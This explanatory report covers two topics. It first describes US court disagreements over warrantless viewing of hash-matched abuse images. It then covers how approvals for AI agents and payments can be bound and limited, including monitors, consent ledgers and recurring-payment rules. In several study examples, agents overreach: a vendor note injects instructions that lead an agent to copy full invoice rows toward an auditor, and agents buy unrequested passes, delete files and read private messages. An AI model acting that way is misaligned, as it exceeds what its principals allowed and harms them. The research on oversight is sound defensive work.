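
The laws on credit and medical care deal with cases that differ from person to person. American courts have considered an apparently easier situation, in which a person examines a file and software later finds an identical copy. They disagree about whether the earlier examination covers the copy.

The cases involve images of child sexual abuse. When a trained Google reviewer concludes that a file shows such abuse, Google stores the file's hash, a short code computed from its content, and a category describing what the image shows. Software then compares the hashes of other users' files with the stored ones. If it finds a match, Google may report the new file without anyone opening it. Google sends the report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which forwards such reports to the police.

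The dispute is over what the police may do next. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires them to get a warrant from a judge before searching private property. It does not restrict private companies. If a company's employee has already searched something, the police may usually repeat that search without a warrant, as long as they go no further than the employee did.

Two older Supreme Court cases set the limits. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), workers at a delivery company opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called federal agents. The Court held that the agents could reopen the parcel without a warrant because they were virtually certain to find nothing significant beyond what the workers had described. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), people who had received boxes of film by mistake read the explicit labels but could not make out the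 pictures. The Court held that federal agents needed a warrant to watch the films because nobody had watched them before.

A matched file resembles the parcel in *Jacobsen* if the employee's earlier look counts as a look at the new copy. Otherwise, it resembles the unwatched films.

### Why some courts accept the match

Each federal appeals court, called a circuit, sets binding rules for the courts in its region. The Fifth Circuit, in *United States v. Reddick* (2018), and the Sixth, in *United States v. Miller* (2020), allowed police to open matched files without a warrant. Both relied on the near-perfect accuracy of hash matching. If two files with the same hash are the same file, an officer who opens the second learns only what the company had already discovered.

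The Eleventh Circuit joined them in July 2026 in *United States v. Brillhart*. Google had reported four files from Richard Brillhart's email accounts. Its employees had looked at three, and software had matched the fourth. The police officer who received the report understood that someone had already examined the same image in another user's account, and she opened the file without a warrant.

The court saw matching as a way to save one person from having to confirm what another had already concluded. It thought a computer was less likely than a human to confuse two images, since people do not compare pictures pixel by pixel. Witnesses had testified that files with the same hash are the same file, and nobody had contradicted them. The court also cited a guide for judges that puts the chance of two different sets of data sharing a hash at less than one in a billion.

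The court rejected the comparison with the film labels in *Walter*. A label is someone's description of a film and may be wrong, whereas software calculates a hash from the same ones and zeros that produce the picture, so the hash changes if the picture does. The court also thought it irrelevant that an officer would notice more detail than Google's report contained. In earlier cases it had considered whether the private party had examined the item, not how thoroughly. In one of them, a search of a single box had justified searching the other 12 on the same shrink-wrapped pallet.

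*Brillhart* still depends on a person having examined the original first. The court expressly left open whether a match would be enough if no person had done so.

### Why other courts refuse it

The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), which concerned email attachments that no Google employee had opened. The Second Circuit agreed in *United States v. Maher* (2024), reasoning that the match gave police only a hash, while opening the file showed them exactly what was in the picture.

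The Fourth Circuit gives the fullest explanation in *United States v. Lowers* (2026). Google's software had matched 156 files in one online storage account, and a reviewer opened 31 of them. A detective in Virginia later viewed at least three of the 125 unopened files without a warrant.

The central argument is that Fourth Amendment rights are personal. Nico Lowers could not have complained if the police had searched a stranger's account, because he had no right to privacy there. The court reasoned that if a search of the stranger's file could not violate Lowers's privacy, it also could not take away his privacy in his own file, even if both files contained the same image. The Eleventh Circuit replied that a match does establish a personal link, since it shows that the same file a reviewer had examined was now in the suspect's own account.

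For example, a manager approves an employee's claim for a £60 restaurant bill, and a colleague later submits an identical copy of the receipt. The manager has already judged whether the receipt is genuine, but she has not decided whether the company should pay the colleague. The match is also a reason to suspect that two people are claiming for the same meal. How far her first judgement applies depends on whether the question is about the document or the person.

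*Lowers* also depended on missing evidence. The prosecution had declined a hearing at which it could have proved that Google's software was accurate, and the trial judge had relied on findings from other cases. The only evidence counted against the software's accuracy, because a Google employee had written that it finds "exact or very similar" images. The Fourth Circuit held that the government must prove a system's reliability, whereas the Sixth Circuit had put the burden on the defendant, who is in a poor position to test a company's private software.

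Even a perfect match repeats any mistake the first reviewer made. If a reviewer wrongly labels an innocent family photograph and software finds 400 copies, all 400 reports will be wrong even though the matches are correct. The one-in-a-billion figure measures only the chance of confusing two files. The Fourth Circuit cited a case in which Facebook had reported a match for images that did not meet the legal definition of abuse material. The cartoon in Meta's image bank caused the same kind of error.

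The record in *Lowers* did not indicate that Google keeps the original file as well as its hash. Without that file, the only way to check the first reviewer's judgement is to open a later user's copy. The record also contained nothing about how Google trains its reviewers or how often they are wrong. A company that relies on old judgements should be able to answer those questions in any court.

The stricter rule slows an investigation somewhat but does not stop it, because the police can ask a judge for a warrant before opening the file. In *Lowers*, they had held the files for months without looking at them. The court nevertheless upheld Lowers's conviction because the evidence used against him came to light months later, through several other events. Bloomberg Law's *Child-Porn Image-Matching Search Flouts Constitution, Court Says* (2024) reports that the court in *Maher* also refused to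 exclude the evidence.

### The position in 2026

Among the federal appeals courts that have ruled directly on the question, the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits let an employee's earlier viewing cover the later match, while the Second, Fourth and Ninth do not. One of the three judges in *Lowers* would have followed the Fifth and Sixth Circuits.

In January 2026, Wisconsin's highest court upheld a warrantless search of a 16-second Snapchat video. According to the opinion on FindLaw, nobody at Snapchat or the national clearing house had watched the video before a state employee opened it. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026) quotes the court as describing a match to "visually similar files" that people had viewed earlier. That standard is looser than the one in *Brillhart*, where any change to the file would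 have changed its hash. The argument that police learn nothing new is weaker when the two files may differ.

The defendant, Michael Gasper, asked the US Supreme Court to review the decision. The docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026) shows that the state declined to respond, that the Court then requested a response, and that the justices were due to consider the petition on 28 September.

A related dispute is whether users give up their Fourth Amendment rights in stored files by accepting a provider's terms of service. In May 2026, the Seventh Circuit held that Adam Blocker had done so by agreeing to terms that allowed the provider to review and disclose his files. The Fourth Circuit had rejected a similar argument in *Lowers*, holding that Google's warning that it "may" analyse files reduced the user's privacy but did not end it.

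Nearly two months after the Seventh Circuit's ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that police had conducted a search when they obtained a phone user's location data from Google. In *Blocker v. United States*, Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues (2026) rely on that decision in asking the Court to hear Blocker's case. They argue that accepting a company's terms is not agreeing to a police search. If the Seventh Circuit is right, a person who clicks "agree" to store photographs can approve a warrantless search years in advance.

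## Tying an approval to one exact action

The strictest way to keep an approval from being applied to other actions is to tie it to a single one. The approval specifies the action, the object, the amount and the recipient. It can be used only once, and it becomes invalid if any of these details changes. Under this design, the finance manager who approved a £4,000 invoice would have approved only that invoice, and each of the 40 later payments would have needed separate approval.

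### Comparing fingerprints

Software can enforce such an approval with a hash, the kind of short code that Google uses to recognise copies of a file. Here it serves as a fingerprint of the approved action. The check has four steps:

1. The software writes out the proposed payment in a fixed format.
2. It shows those details to the manager. If she approves, it stores their fingerprint with her answer.
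3. Just before paying, it computes a second fingerprint from the order it is about to send to the bank.
4. It pays only if the two fingerprints match and the approval is still unused.

Suppose the £22,000 invoice reaches the manager with the supplier's usual bank account on it, and she approves it. Before the payment goes out, the account number in the supplier's record changes. The comparison might look like this, with invented fingerprints:

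| Detail | What the manager approved | What the software is about to send |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pay invoice 1081 | Pay invoice 1081 |
| Amount | £22,000 | £22,000 |
| Account ending | 3310 | 8827 |
| Fingerprint | 7c1e | b052 |

Only the account differs, but that is enough to change the fingerprint, so the software holds the payment and asks again.

The check protects only the details included in the fixed format. If the format left out the account number, the two fingerprints would match and the money would be sent, just as it was under the "always allow" rule. The format also has to write the same amount the same way every time. "£22,000" and "22000.00 GBP" produce different fingerprints, so inconsistency would block payments that nobody had altered.

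A match doesn't prove that a payment is right, either. If the prompt had shown the new account and the manager had approved it without noticing the change, the payment would have matched her approval and the software would have made it.

Using each approval only once matters most when something fails. If a payment request reaches the bank but the bank's reply is lost, a program that simply tries again could pay twice. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called EffectMatch that marks an approval as used before it sends the request, and even a crash does not restore the approval. The drawback is that a person may have to find out whether the first payment arrived before anyone can approve another.

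The agent should not be able to skip the comparison, which is hard to ensure if the agent holds the company's bank login. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which the agent can only suggest an operation. The user signs the operation's fingerprint together with a value that makes the signature valid only once. A separate program, the custodian, keeps the login details, checks the signature and carries out the operation. The agent receives only the result. The protocol adds less than a millisecond to each action, so the main burden of exact approval is the approver's time.

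An approved request can still have effects that nobody approved. In one EffectMatch example, an agent has permission to mark an invoice as paid, but the database automatically creates a notification when it does. EffectMatch holds back the database changes and compares them with what the approver accepted. If it finds an extra change, it undoes all of them. If it can't tell whether its list of changes is complete, it treats the result as unknown rather than successful. In tests on 206 business tasks, it allowed every correct operation and stopped every faulty one. This works best inside a database, where software can reverse a change before making it final. After a bank transfer has been sent, EffectMatch can only report the discrepancy and stop the steps that depend on the transfer.

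### Payment codes in Europe

European banks already use this design for many online payments. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets rules for strong customer authentication, in which a payer proves her identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a phone. This produces a code that the bank may accept only once. For remote payments, Article 5 also requires "dynamic linking", which means that the bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee, the code must be specific to both, and any change to either makes the code invalid.

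Article 5 does not specify how a bank should identify the payee, which matters when a supplier's name stays the same but its account changes. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has said that a bank may use the account number. A payer can approve the total and all the payees in a batch of payments with one code. The EBA says that if the bank identifies those payees by account number, changing, adding or deleting any one number must invalidate the code for the whole batch.

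Sometimes nobody knows the exact amount in advance. For example, an online grocer may weigh the vegetables after the customer has approved the payment. The European Banking Federation, which represents banks, argued that customers should not have to authenticate again if the final price was within what they could reasonably expect. The EBA took a stricter view, which in effect treats the approved amount as a maximum. A final card payment can go ahead if it is no higher than the amount the customer agreed to. If it is higher, the bank must authenticate the customer again or decline the payment.

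Dynamic linking shows that the payer agreed to a payment, but not that the account belongs to the supplier. A separate bank check compares the payee's name with the name on the account. Euro-area banks have had to offer this check on euro transfers since October 2025, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028*. In the invoice case, a name check would have been more useful than a payment code if the manager had been shown the new account and assumed it was genuine.

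The Commission's regulation also has exemptions, some of which work like standing approvals. For example, a bank may skip authentication for payments to payees on a list the payer has already approved, or for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee. Companies can also be exempt when they use dedicated payment systems that regulators consider secure enough. A company therefore can't assume its bank will check each payment its agent makes in this way.

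These rules still apply in December 2026. The European Parliament is due to vote on a replacement for the underlying payments law, provisionally on 14 December, but most of the new provisions would not take effect until late 2028 or 2029.

### Code reviews that expire when the code changes

Software teams face a similar problem when a developer edits a set of changes after a colleague has approved it. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes a setting that records the exact changes a reviewer approved. If the changes later differ from that record, GitHub dismisses the approval as stale, and nobody can add them to the protected code until someone approves them again. Since 2023, according to GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), an approval has also counted only towards the set of changes the reviewer gave it for.

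Teams have to switch on the dismissal setting, and GitHub's rules for protected code do not apply to administrators by default. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, recommends the setting in *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, because without it faulty code can reach the main version of a program without review.

GitLab cancels approvals by default when someone adds changes. According to GitLab's *Merge request approval settings*, it compares a fingerprint of the proposed changes before and after each update. If a developer only moves the same changes onto a newer version of the project, the fingerprint can stay the same and the approval can survive. (GitHub's setting is stricter here, since a change in the code underneath can also cancel an approval.)

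Strict cancellation can be tiresome. Suppose five people approve a change of 2,000 lines and the developer then corrects a spelling mistake in a comment. All five must approve again, and probably none of them will reread the 2,000 lines. To reduce this repetition, GitLab can cancel only the approvals of people responsible for the files that changed, and GitHub can keep the old approvals as long as someone other than the last contributor approves the latest version. GitHub still advises teams worried about unreviewed additions to cancel all old approvals.

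### What the approver has to see

A fingerprint is useful only if it comes from the same content that the approver saw. The developers of TYPO3, a system for managing websites, found that one screen in their AI agent tool accepted a simple yes and could approve an action it had never displayed. Another screen did check that the pending action was the one the reviewer had seen. They fixed this in *ADR-132* by having one component compute the fingerprint for both the display and the check. The European payment rules similarly require banks to protect the information on the payer's screen as well as the code.

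An approver may see the exact command and still not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of AI agents damaging or mishandling files. In 31 of them, a person was shown a command but not its effect on the files. One example is "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The fingerprint of such a command should include the script's content, so that a later edit cancels the approval. The prompt should also describe what the script will change. Salerno and colleagues also suggest that prompts show whether an action can be undone.

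For the £22,000 invoice, the prompt should show the amount, the supplier and the account, and that the company has never paid this account before. The last fact is the most important, and it comes from the earlier payments, not the invoice.

### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) shows that exact approval can fail even when the approver sees every detail of the next action. In its example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". A note from a vendor misleads the agent into copying the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and the fingerprint would match, but sending the file is forbidden because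 it contains the full rows the agent copied in several steps earlier.

The proposed solution is a running record called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. Software, not the agent, records each step and tracks which files came from which sources. If the agent reads the invoice rows and then writes a new file, the ledger marks that file as possibly containing those rows. When the agent asks to send it, the prompt repeats the user's original restriction word for word and shows the exact file and recipient. It also shows the combined effect, which is that a file made from raw invoice rows will go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the ledger entries behind that statement, and the prompt shows any gaps in the record.

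The researchers tested the ledger on 80 volunteers, who each decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four types of prompt. The third and fourth types contained the same facts, arranged differently.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
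| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged in the ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Showing people more of the relevant facts accounts for most of the improvement. Whether the ledger's arrangement adds any benefit is uncertain. After adjustment, the arrangement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the ledger.

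The case for keeping a running record is stronger when software uses the record directly. The researchers' monitor detected 69 of 80 staged violations that built up over several steps, but only 16 without its memory of what had accumulated. Letting the monitor block actions without asking anyone cut one agent's runs with an unauthorised effect from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. These results depend on a complete record. When part of it was missing, the monitor detected 51 of the 80 violations.

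Money can add up in the same way, as the 39 ordinary payments to the supplier did. Even if the manager had approved each payment separately, they would not have seen the sum unless each prompt showed a running total. In their review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues count limits on accumulated actions among the main unsolved problems in controlling AI agents.

### Fatigue

The main objection to exact approval is fatigue, because people must be asked far more often. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, and the rate fell from about 17% to about 5% as they saw more prompts. Of the 1,053 planted commands, the company's automated reviewer stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped six that the reviewer had missed. Adding the testers' refusals to the reviewer's would have raised the share caught only from 89.0%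 to 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product on people who were not working on their own projects. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The planted commands were also meant to be obvious, and one wrong account number on an otherwise normal invoice would probably be harder to spot.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend among people doing real work. The study covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents in public projects over about seven months. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between their earliest and latest reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of code written by humans fell in the same projects, so the reviewers were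 not becoming more lenient in general.

The agents' code may have improved during those months, which would make the rise in approvals reasonable. The drop in comments is consistent with this, since reviewers have less to say about code they are happy with. Even in their latest reviews, these reviewers approved only 42.4% of the time, compared with 97% for Claude Code's permission prompts. People seem to pay closer attention when reviewing a finished piece of code than when answering a stream of small requests, although the two tasks differ in many other ways.

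Better prompts may help people judge each request, but they also take longer to read. At the speeds in Hossain and colleagues' study, 100 decisions a day would take about 27 minutes with short descriptions and 55 minutes with the ledger. The volunteers had a reason to stay alert because half of the requests were unsafe, whereas a finance manager might see one bad payment in several hundred.

### Asking less often about larger decisions

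The usual remedy for approval fatigue is to ask for fewer approvals and save them for plans and actions with serious consequences. Anthropic's data give this some support. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission prompts, so they seem to think harder about decisions that affect the whole task. But a user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, not because she has noticed a danger. The experiment planted dangerous commands only in permission prompts, so it can't show whether people would catch a dangerous plan more often.

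Experienced users let Claude Code act without asking more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They may be monitoring the work as a whole instead of approving each routine action, but interrupting an agent helps only if the user is watching before the damage occurs.

An approval for a larger decision can still be exact. The finance manager could approve a weekly list of ten invoices, with one fingerprint covering every amount and account. If any account number then changed, the whole list would need a new approval, as a batch of payments does under the European rules. At ten payments per list, the 41 payments would have needed five approvals. The prompt could put the one new account at the top, where she would be more likely to see it than after 40 separate requests.

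This works for invoices because the company knows what it will pay before it pays. It works less well for an agent investigating a software fault, because the agent often can't specify its fifth step until it has the result of the fourth. Zhou and Zhang point out that a plan is often incomplete when the user hands over a task. If the user approves "find and fix the fault", the software must either ask again about every new step or apply her approval to steps she has not seen.

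A workable compromise is to let the agent investigate freely in a place where it can do no lasting harm, and to require exact approval before it deletes data, sends information outside the organisation or changes a system that customers use. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, even with its automated reviewer on. Hossain and colleagues similarly suggest that software should block clear violations and send a person the cases it can't decide, with a note of the missing evidence.

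Someone must still decide which consequences are serious enough to need a fresh approval, and a mistake in that decision is harder to notice than an approval clicked in error. If the company had required exact approval only for payments above £25,000, the £22,000 payment to the new account would have gone through without a prompt.

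## Writing standing approvals with limits

A £25,000 threshold limits only the amount. A standing approval can set several limits at once, so that the software skips the prompt only for actions within all of them. Any other action goes back to a person for exact approval, unless the approver has ruled it out.

### Eight limits

An approver can limit:

1. the kind of action, such as paying an invoice but not issuing a refund
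2. the object, such as invoices that match a purchase order, or files in one folder
3. the recipient, preferably by account number or address, since a name can stay the same while the account changes
4. the amount each time
5. the total over a period
6. the number of uses
7. the end date
8. acts that the approval never covers, even if they are within every other limit

The most important limit depends on the task. OBIE's *Variable Recurring Payments (VRPs)*, a paper by the body that wrote Britain's open banking standards, gives several examples. A homeowner lets her electricity supplier take up to £100 a month, a passenger lets a taxi app charge up to £45 a ride, and a subscriber who worries she'll forget to cancel sets her payments to stop after six months.

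In the invoice case, the finance manager could have written this on 1 January instead of clicking "always allow":

> The agent may pay this supplier's invoices if they match a purchase order and the goods have arrived. It must pay into the account ending 3310. Each payment may be up to £5,000, with at most five payments and £20,000 in total in a calendar month. This approval ends on 30 June. It never covers payment into another account, payment before delivery or a change to the supplier's bank details.

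| Limit | What the manager allows | Does it stop the £22,000 payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of action | Paying an invoice | No |
| Object | Invoices that match an order, after delivery | Only if there was no such order or delivery |
| Recipient | The account ending 3310 | Yes, because the new account ends 8827 |
| Amount each time | £5,000 | Yes |
| Total per month | £20,000 | Yes |
| Number of uses | Five a month | Only if it is at least the sixth that month |
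| End date | 30 June | Only after that date |
| Never covered | Other accounts, early payment, new bank details | Yes, and without offering a prompt |

Four of the limits would certainly stop this payment, but other payments might break only one. A £4,500 invoice with a new account number is within the amount limits, so the software would have to notice the new number. Five invoices of £4,400 to the usual account also come to £22,000. The first four, totalling £17,600, would go through, and the monthly limit would stop the fifth. A second copy of a £4,000 invoice could pass every limit unless the software also checks whether the company has already paid for that order.

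A payment of £6,000 to the usual account would produce a prompt, and the manager could approve it on the spot. If the payment were to a new account, there would be no prompt, and she would have to check the account, perhaps by telephoning the supplier, and then write a new approval. This is more work than clicking a prompt, but suppliers rarely change banks, and fraudsters often pretend that a supplier has done so.

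The limits also let the manager work out, before she agrees, how much could be paid without her seeing it. At £20,000 a month for six months, the most is £120,000. The 39 ordinary payments came to £158,000, so even they would have needed a second approval partway through.

Choosing the amounts is a compromise. The ordinary invoices averaged just over £4,000, so a limit of £4,000 could send many of them back to the manager, who would soon tire of the prompts. A limit of £50,000 would spare her the prompts but would no longer separate ordinary invoices from strange ones.

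### How ConLeash checks a boundary

Software can compare amounts and account numbers exactly. It is harder to tell whether a tool is about to delete something or send out private data, because different tools describe the same act in different ways. ConLeash, the permission system proposed in *Options, Not Clicks*, gives every tool call a common description with four parts:

- input scope, meaning where the data comes from, such as one file, a folder or the whole computer
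- destination, such as the agent's working memory, an internal network or the public internet
- sensitivity, meaning whether the data is private or derives from private data
- effects, such as reading, writing, deleting or running a program

An approved boundary has the same four parts as a call. If a call is (i, d, s, E) and the boundary is (i′, d′, s′, E′), the call passes only if i lies within i′, d within d′, s within s′, and every effect in E is also in E′.

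Suppose a user has let an agent read ordinary files in a sales folder into its working memory. This approval covers reading a price list there. Searching the whole home directory would exceed the approved input scope. Emailing the price list to a customer would send it to an unapproved destination, and deleting it would have an unapproved effect. The approval also excludes opening a file of passwords in the same folder because, although the folder and the effect are allowed, the file exceeds the sensitivity limit.

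When a call fails, ConLeash asks the user to choose a wider boundary, such as this file, this folder or the whole project. Her choice becomes a rule for later calls. She can also write bans in ordinary language, such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients". A ban overrides every permission, and ConLeash blocks the call without asking her. ConLeash also treats data derived from a sensitive file as sensitive, so compressing a private file into an archive does not get it past the ban.

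The researchers tested ConLeash on 984 simulated sessions containing 3,538 tool calls. It decided 98.2% of the calls correctly, letting through 98.3% of the harmless ones and catching 99.4% of those that went too far. It did less well with bans, getting every step right in only 73.9% of the sessions that used several services and broke a ban. Some bans needed distinctions it could not make, such as telling outside guests from colleagues in a calendar invitation.

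The researchers worked out the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own procedure, so these scores measure how reliably ConLeash applies its own definition of a boundary, not whether users would draw the boundaries in the same places.

A second test used 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies. By the same definition, 291 of the 1,435 tool calls crossed a boundary, and ConLeash detected 278 of them. "Always Allow" permissions for a whole tool detected none. Claude Code's auto mode stopped six, although it checks for dangerous actions rather than departures from what the user had approved. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another, and auto mode allowed this as an ordinary file operation.

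In these sessions, about one call in five crossed a boundary, so ConLeash would still have interrupted the developers often. Checking a call against the rules takes 8.2 milliseconds, but an AI model first has to translate the call into the four parts, which takes 4.69 seconds unless the translation is already stored. If the model translates a call wrongly, the check may reach the wrong answer even though it applies the rules exactly.

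The researchers also watched 16 people each do three tasks with ConLeash and three with an ordinary permission prompt. People chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with the ordinary prompt, but ConLeash's permissions applied only within a boundary. Earlier permissions covered 41.9% of the tool calls, so those calls needed no prompt. Fifteen people preferred ConLeash and one had no preference.

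In three more tasks, each person wrote a ban and then worked with a live agent. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 bans. The other three, including "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to enforce correctly.

The participants came from university mailing lists and LinkedIn, more than half used AI agents daily, and one of the researchers moderated each session, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence about ordinary users. The main behavioural result is about how people grant permission, not how often they refuse a bad action when ConLeash prompts them about it.

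ConLeash would give the finance manager only some of the eight limits. Its four parts cover the kind of action, the object and the recipient, and its bans cover acts that are never allowed. None of the four parts covers an amount, a running total or a number of uses, and ConLeash can't express a time limit such as "allow for today". A payment system would have to add those checks.

### When 113 people supervised an agent

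Yan's August 2026 study measured what happened after the prompt appeared. During the simulated day, the agent sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. It overreached seven times, including when it bought a $25 lounge pass, deleted an old work timesheet and read private messages.

One of the three groups decided on every action, and another wrote four broad standing rules in advance. In the third group, an automated reviewer allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant.

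| | Approved every action | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent deciding | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, the 20-point gap between standing rules and case-by-case approval had a plausible range of 8.1 to 32.1 points. The 14.5-point gap with the automated reviewer was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules didn't reliably save time, because people had to spend time writing them.

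The people who wrote rules mostly put off the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Their "never" rules blocked 31 of the 245 overreaching actions they faced, and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to prompts, and people approved 133 of those actions.

Firm rules did better than the overall result suggests. They decided 46 overreaching actions and blocked 31 (67%), compared with 59.6% for people who reviewed each action. But people who choose "never" may be more cautious than others, so this does not prove that firm rules would work as well for everyone.

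It is unclear why the rule-writers approved so much at the prompt. "Never" rules may have contributed by removing the actions people were most likely to refuse. But even if all 31 of those actions had produced prompts and people had refused every one, the approval rate would still have been 58%. Writing rules may also have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, although Yan did not test this. Participants in all three groups said they felt in control.

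"Never" rules also have a drawback, since they blocked 11 actions that the trip required. For private data, a ban would have blocked nothing necessary, because both of the agent's actions were overreach. Still, only 10 of the 35 people chose one. The rest were writing a rule for unknown future cases, so it was reasonable for them to want to keep the decision open.

The study was short and nobody's money was at risk. Nineteen of the 35 rule-writers also joined late, when Yan was assigning all new recruits to that group. Excluding the late recruits widens the gap with case-by-case approval slightly, to 25 points, so they do not explain the result.

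### Why the two studies agree

ConLeash's benchmark measured whether software detects an agent leaving an approved boundary, while Yan measured how much overreach was carried out, including actions people approved when prompted. ConLeash could detect 99.4% of actions outside the boundary, and most would still happen if its users approved them as readily as Yan's rule-writers did.

The rules also differed in scope. One of Yan's participants had to choose a single answer for all spending, which covered both the $35 airport ride she had asked for and a lounge pass she had not. Since "allow" would approve both purchases and "never" would block both, "ask" was the natural choice. With ConLeash, people saw a specific request and could allow it for one folder or recipient. They had less reason to put off the decision because saying yes did not approve every request of that kind.

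The results favour narrow rules that decide in advance whether an action is allowed. An approver should allow routine cases, forbid acts that the task never needs, and keep "ask" for the few cases that call for human judgement. Yan suggests showing people examples of the actions a rule would send back to them, so that they realise "ask" is not a safe middle option. For actions that software can reverse, a short countdown could let the user cancel before the agent proceeds.

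Yan also suggests that software look for patterns in people's answers. If a user keeps approving messages to the same colleague, the software could offer a rule for that colleague alone and continue to ask about new recipients. The user should confirm the rule herself, because repeated approvals may only mean that she is tired, as Salerno and colleagues warned.

Another problem with broad categories is that, unlike account numbers, they require software to decide what belongs in them. Yan built a program that uses an AI model to sort tools by their descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. When the program reclassified ten deliberately difficult tools, it gave five of them different action labels. These problems did not affect the 113 participants, because Yan had fixed the categories of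 their 18 actions beforehand.

### Standing payments in Britain

Banks and payment companies have written limited approvals for years. In Britain, a variable recurring payment lets a customer authenticate once with her bank, after which a payment company can make payments for her that can vary in date and amount.

According to OBIE, such a customer has explicitly consented to a later payment she does not authenticate separately only if her original consent fixed the payee, fixed or capped the number or frequency of payments, and set clear limits on their value. If the limits are unreasonably loose, the payment company cannot treat each payment as one she agreed to. By that standard, the finance manager's "always allow" click would not count as consent to any of the 40 later payments.

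In an example from Open Banking UK's *Variable Recurring Payments / Sweeping FAQs*, a customer allows payments of up to £100 each and £1,000 in total per calendar month. Two separate companies enforce these limits. The payment company must not request more, and the bank must refuse if it does. A mistake by one company is therefore not enough to take more than the customer allowed. An AI agent that checks its own limits lacks this second check.

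The British rules also settle details that anyone writing a monthly limit will meet:

- A calendar month starts afresh on the first. The finance manager's £20,000 limit would allow £20,000 on 31 January and another £20,000 the next day. A British consent can combine up to six periods, so a weekly limit could prevent this.
- A consent that starts partway through a month gets only part of the monthly amount. With £31 a month from 15 October, the customer can pay £17 in October.
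- A rejected payment does not use up the allowance, but a refund does not restore it.
- Two consents for the same payee count separately. If each allows £1,000 a month, the payee can receive £2,000.

Many existing payments of this kind only move a customer's money between her own accounts. On 2 June 2026, the UK Payments Initiative launched a scheme for paying businesses and government. The customer agrees who can collect money, how much they can take and how long the permission lasts, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *UK Payments Initiative* (2026). A&O Shearman's *UKPI launches new payments scheme* lists government, utilities, charities and financial services among the first uses, but does not mention ordinary suppliers' invoices.

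End dates are the weakest part of the British design. Open Banking UK allows a consent with no end date to last indefinitely. Modulr, a payment company, requires its clients to set a maximum per payment and per period, but according to its *Creating a cVRP Consent*, the expiry date is optional and defaults to the bank's value.

Open Banking Limited's *cVRP Rulebook* (2025), an early draft of the rules for commercial payments, was stricter. Before agreeing, the customer would learn the payee's legal name and account details, as well as the expiry date. Payment companies would have to set limits in proportion to the expected frequency, duration and size of the payments. For regular payments that vary, the customer would also get at least 48 hours' notice of the date and amount, with time to cancel. The final rulebook may differ.

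### Standing payments in India

India's central bank sets some of the limits itself. The Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026), in force since 21 April, covers recurring payments by card, prepaid account and UPI, the country's instant payment system. A customer must pass an extra authentication check to set up a standing approval, called an e-mandate, and to make the first payment, although one check can cover both.

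Later payments of up to ₹15,000 each need no further check. The limit is ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills. If the amount varies, the customer can set a lower maximum. Every Indian e-mandate must have a validity period, which the customer can change, whereas British customers can leave the end date blank.

The customer also gets at least 24 hours' notice of nearly every payment, including the merchant's name, the amount and the time. (Automatic top-ups for road tolls and transport cards are exempt.) She can opt out of that payment or the whole e-mandate, but if she does nothing, the payment goes ahead. This takes less effort than responding to a prompt for each payment, but she won't catch an unwanted payment if she ignores the notices.

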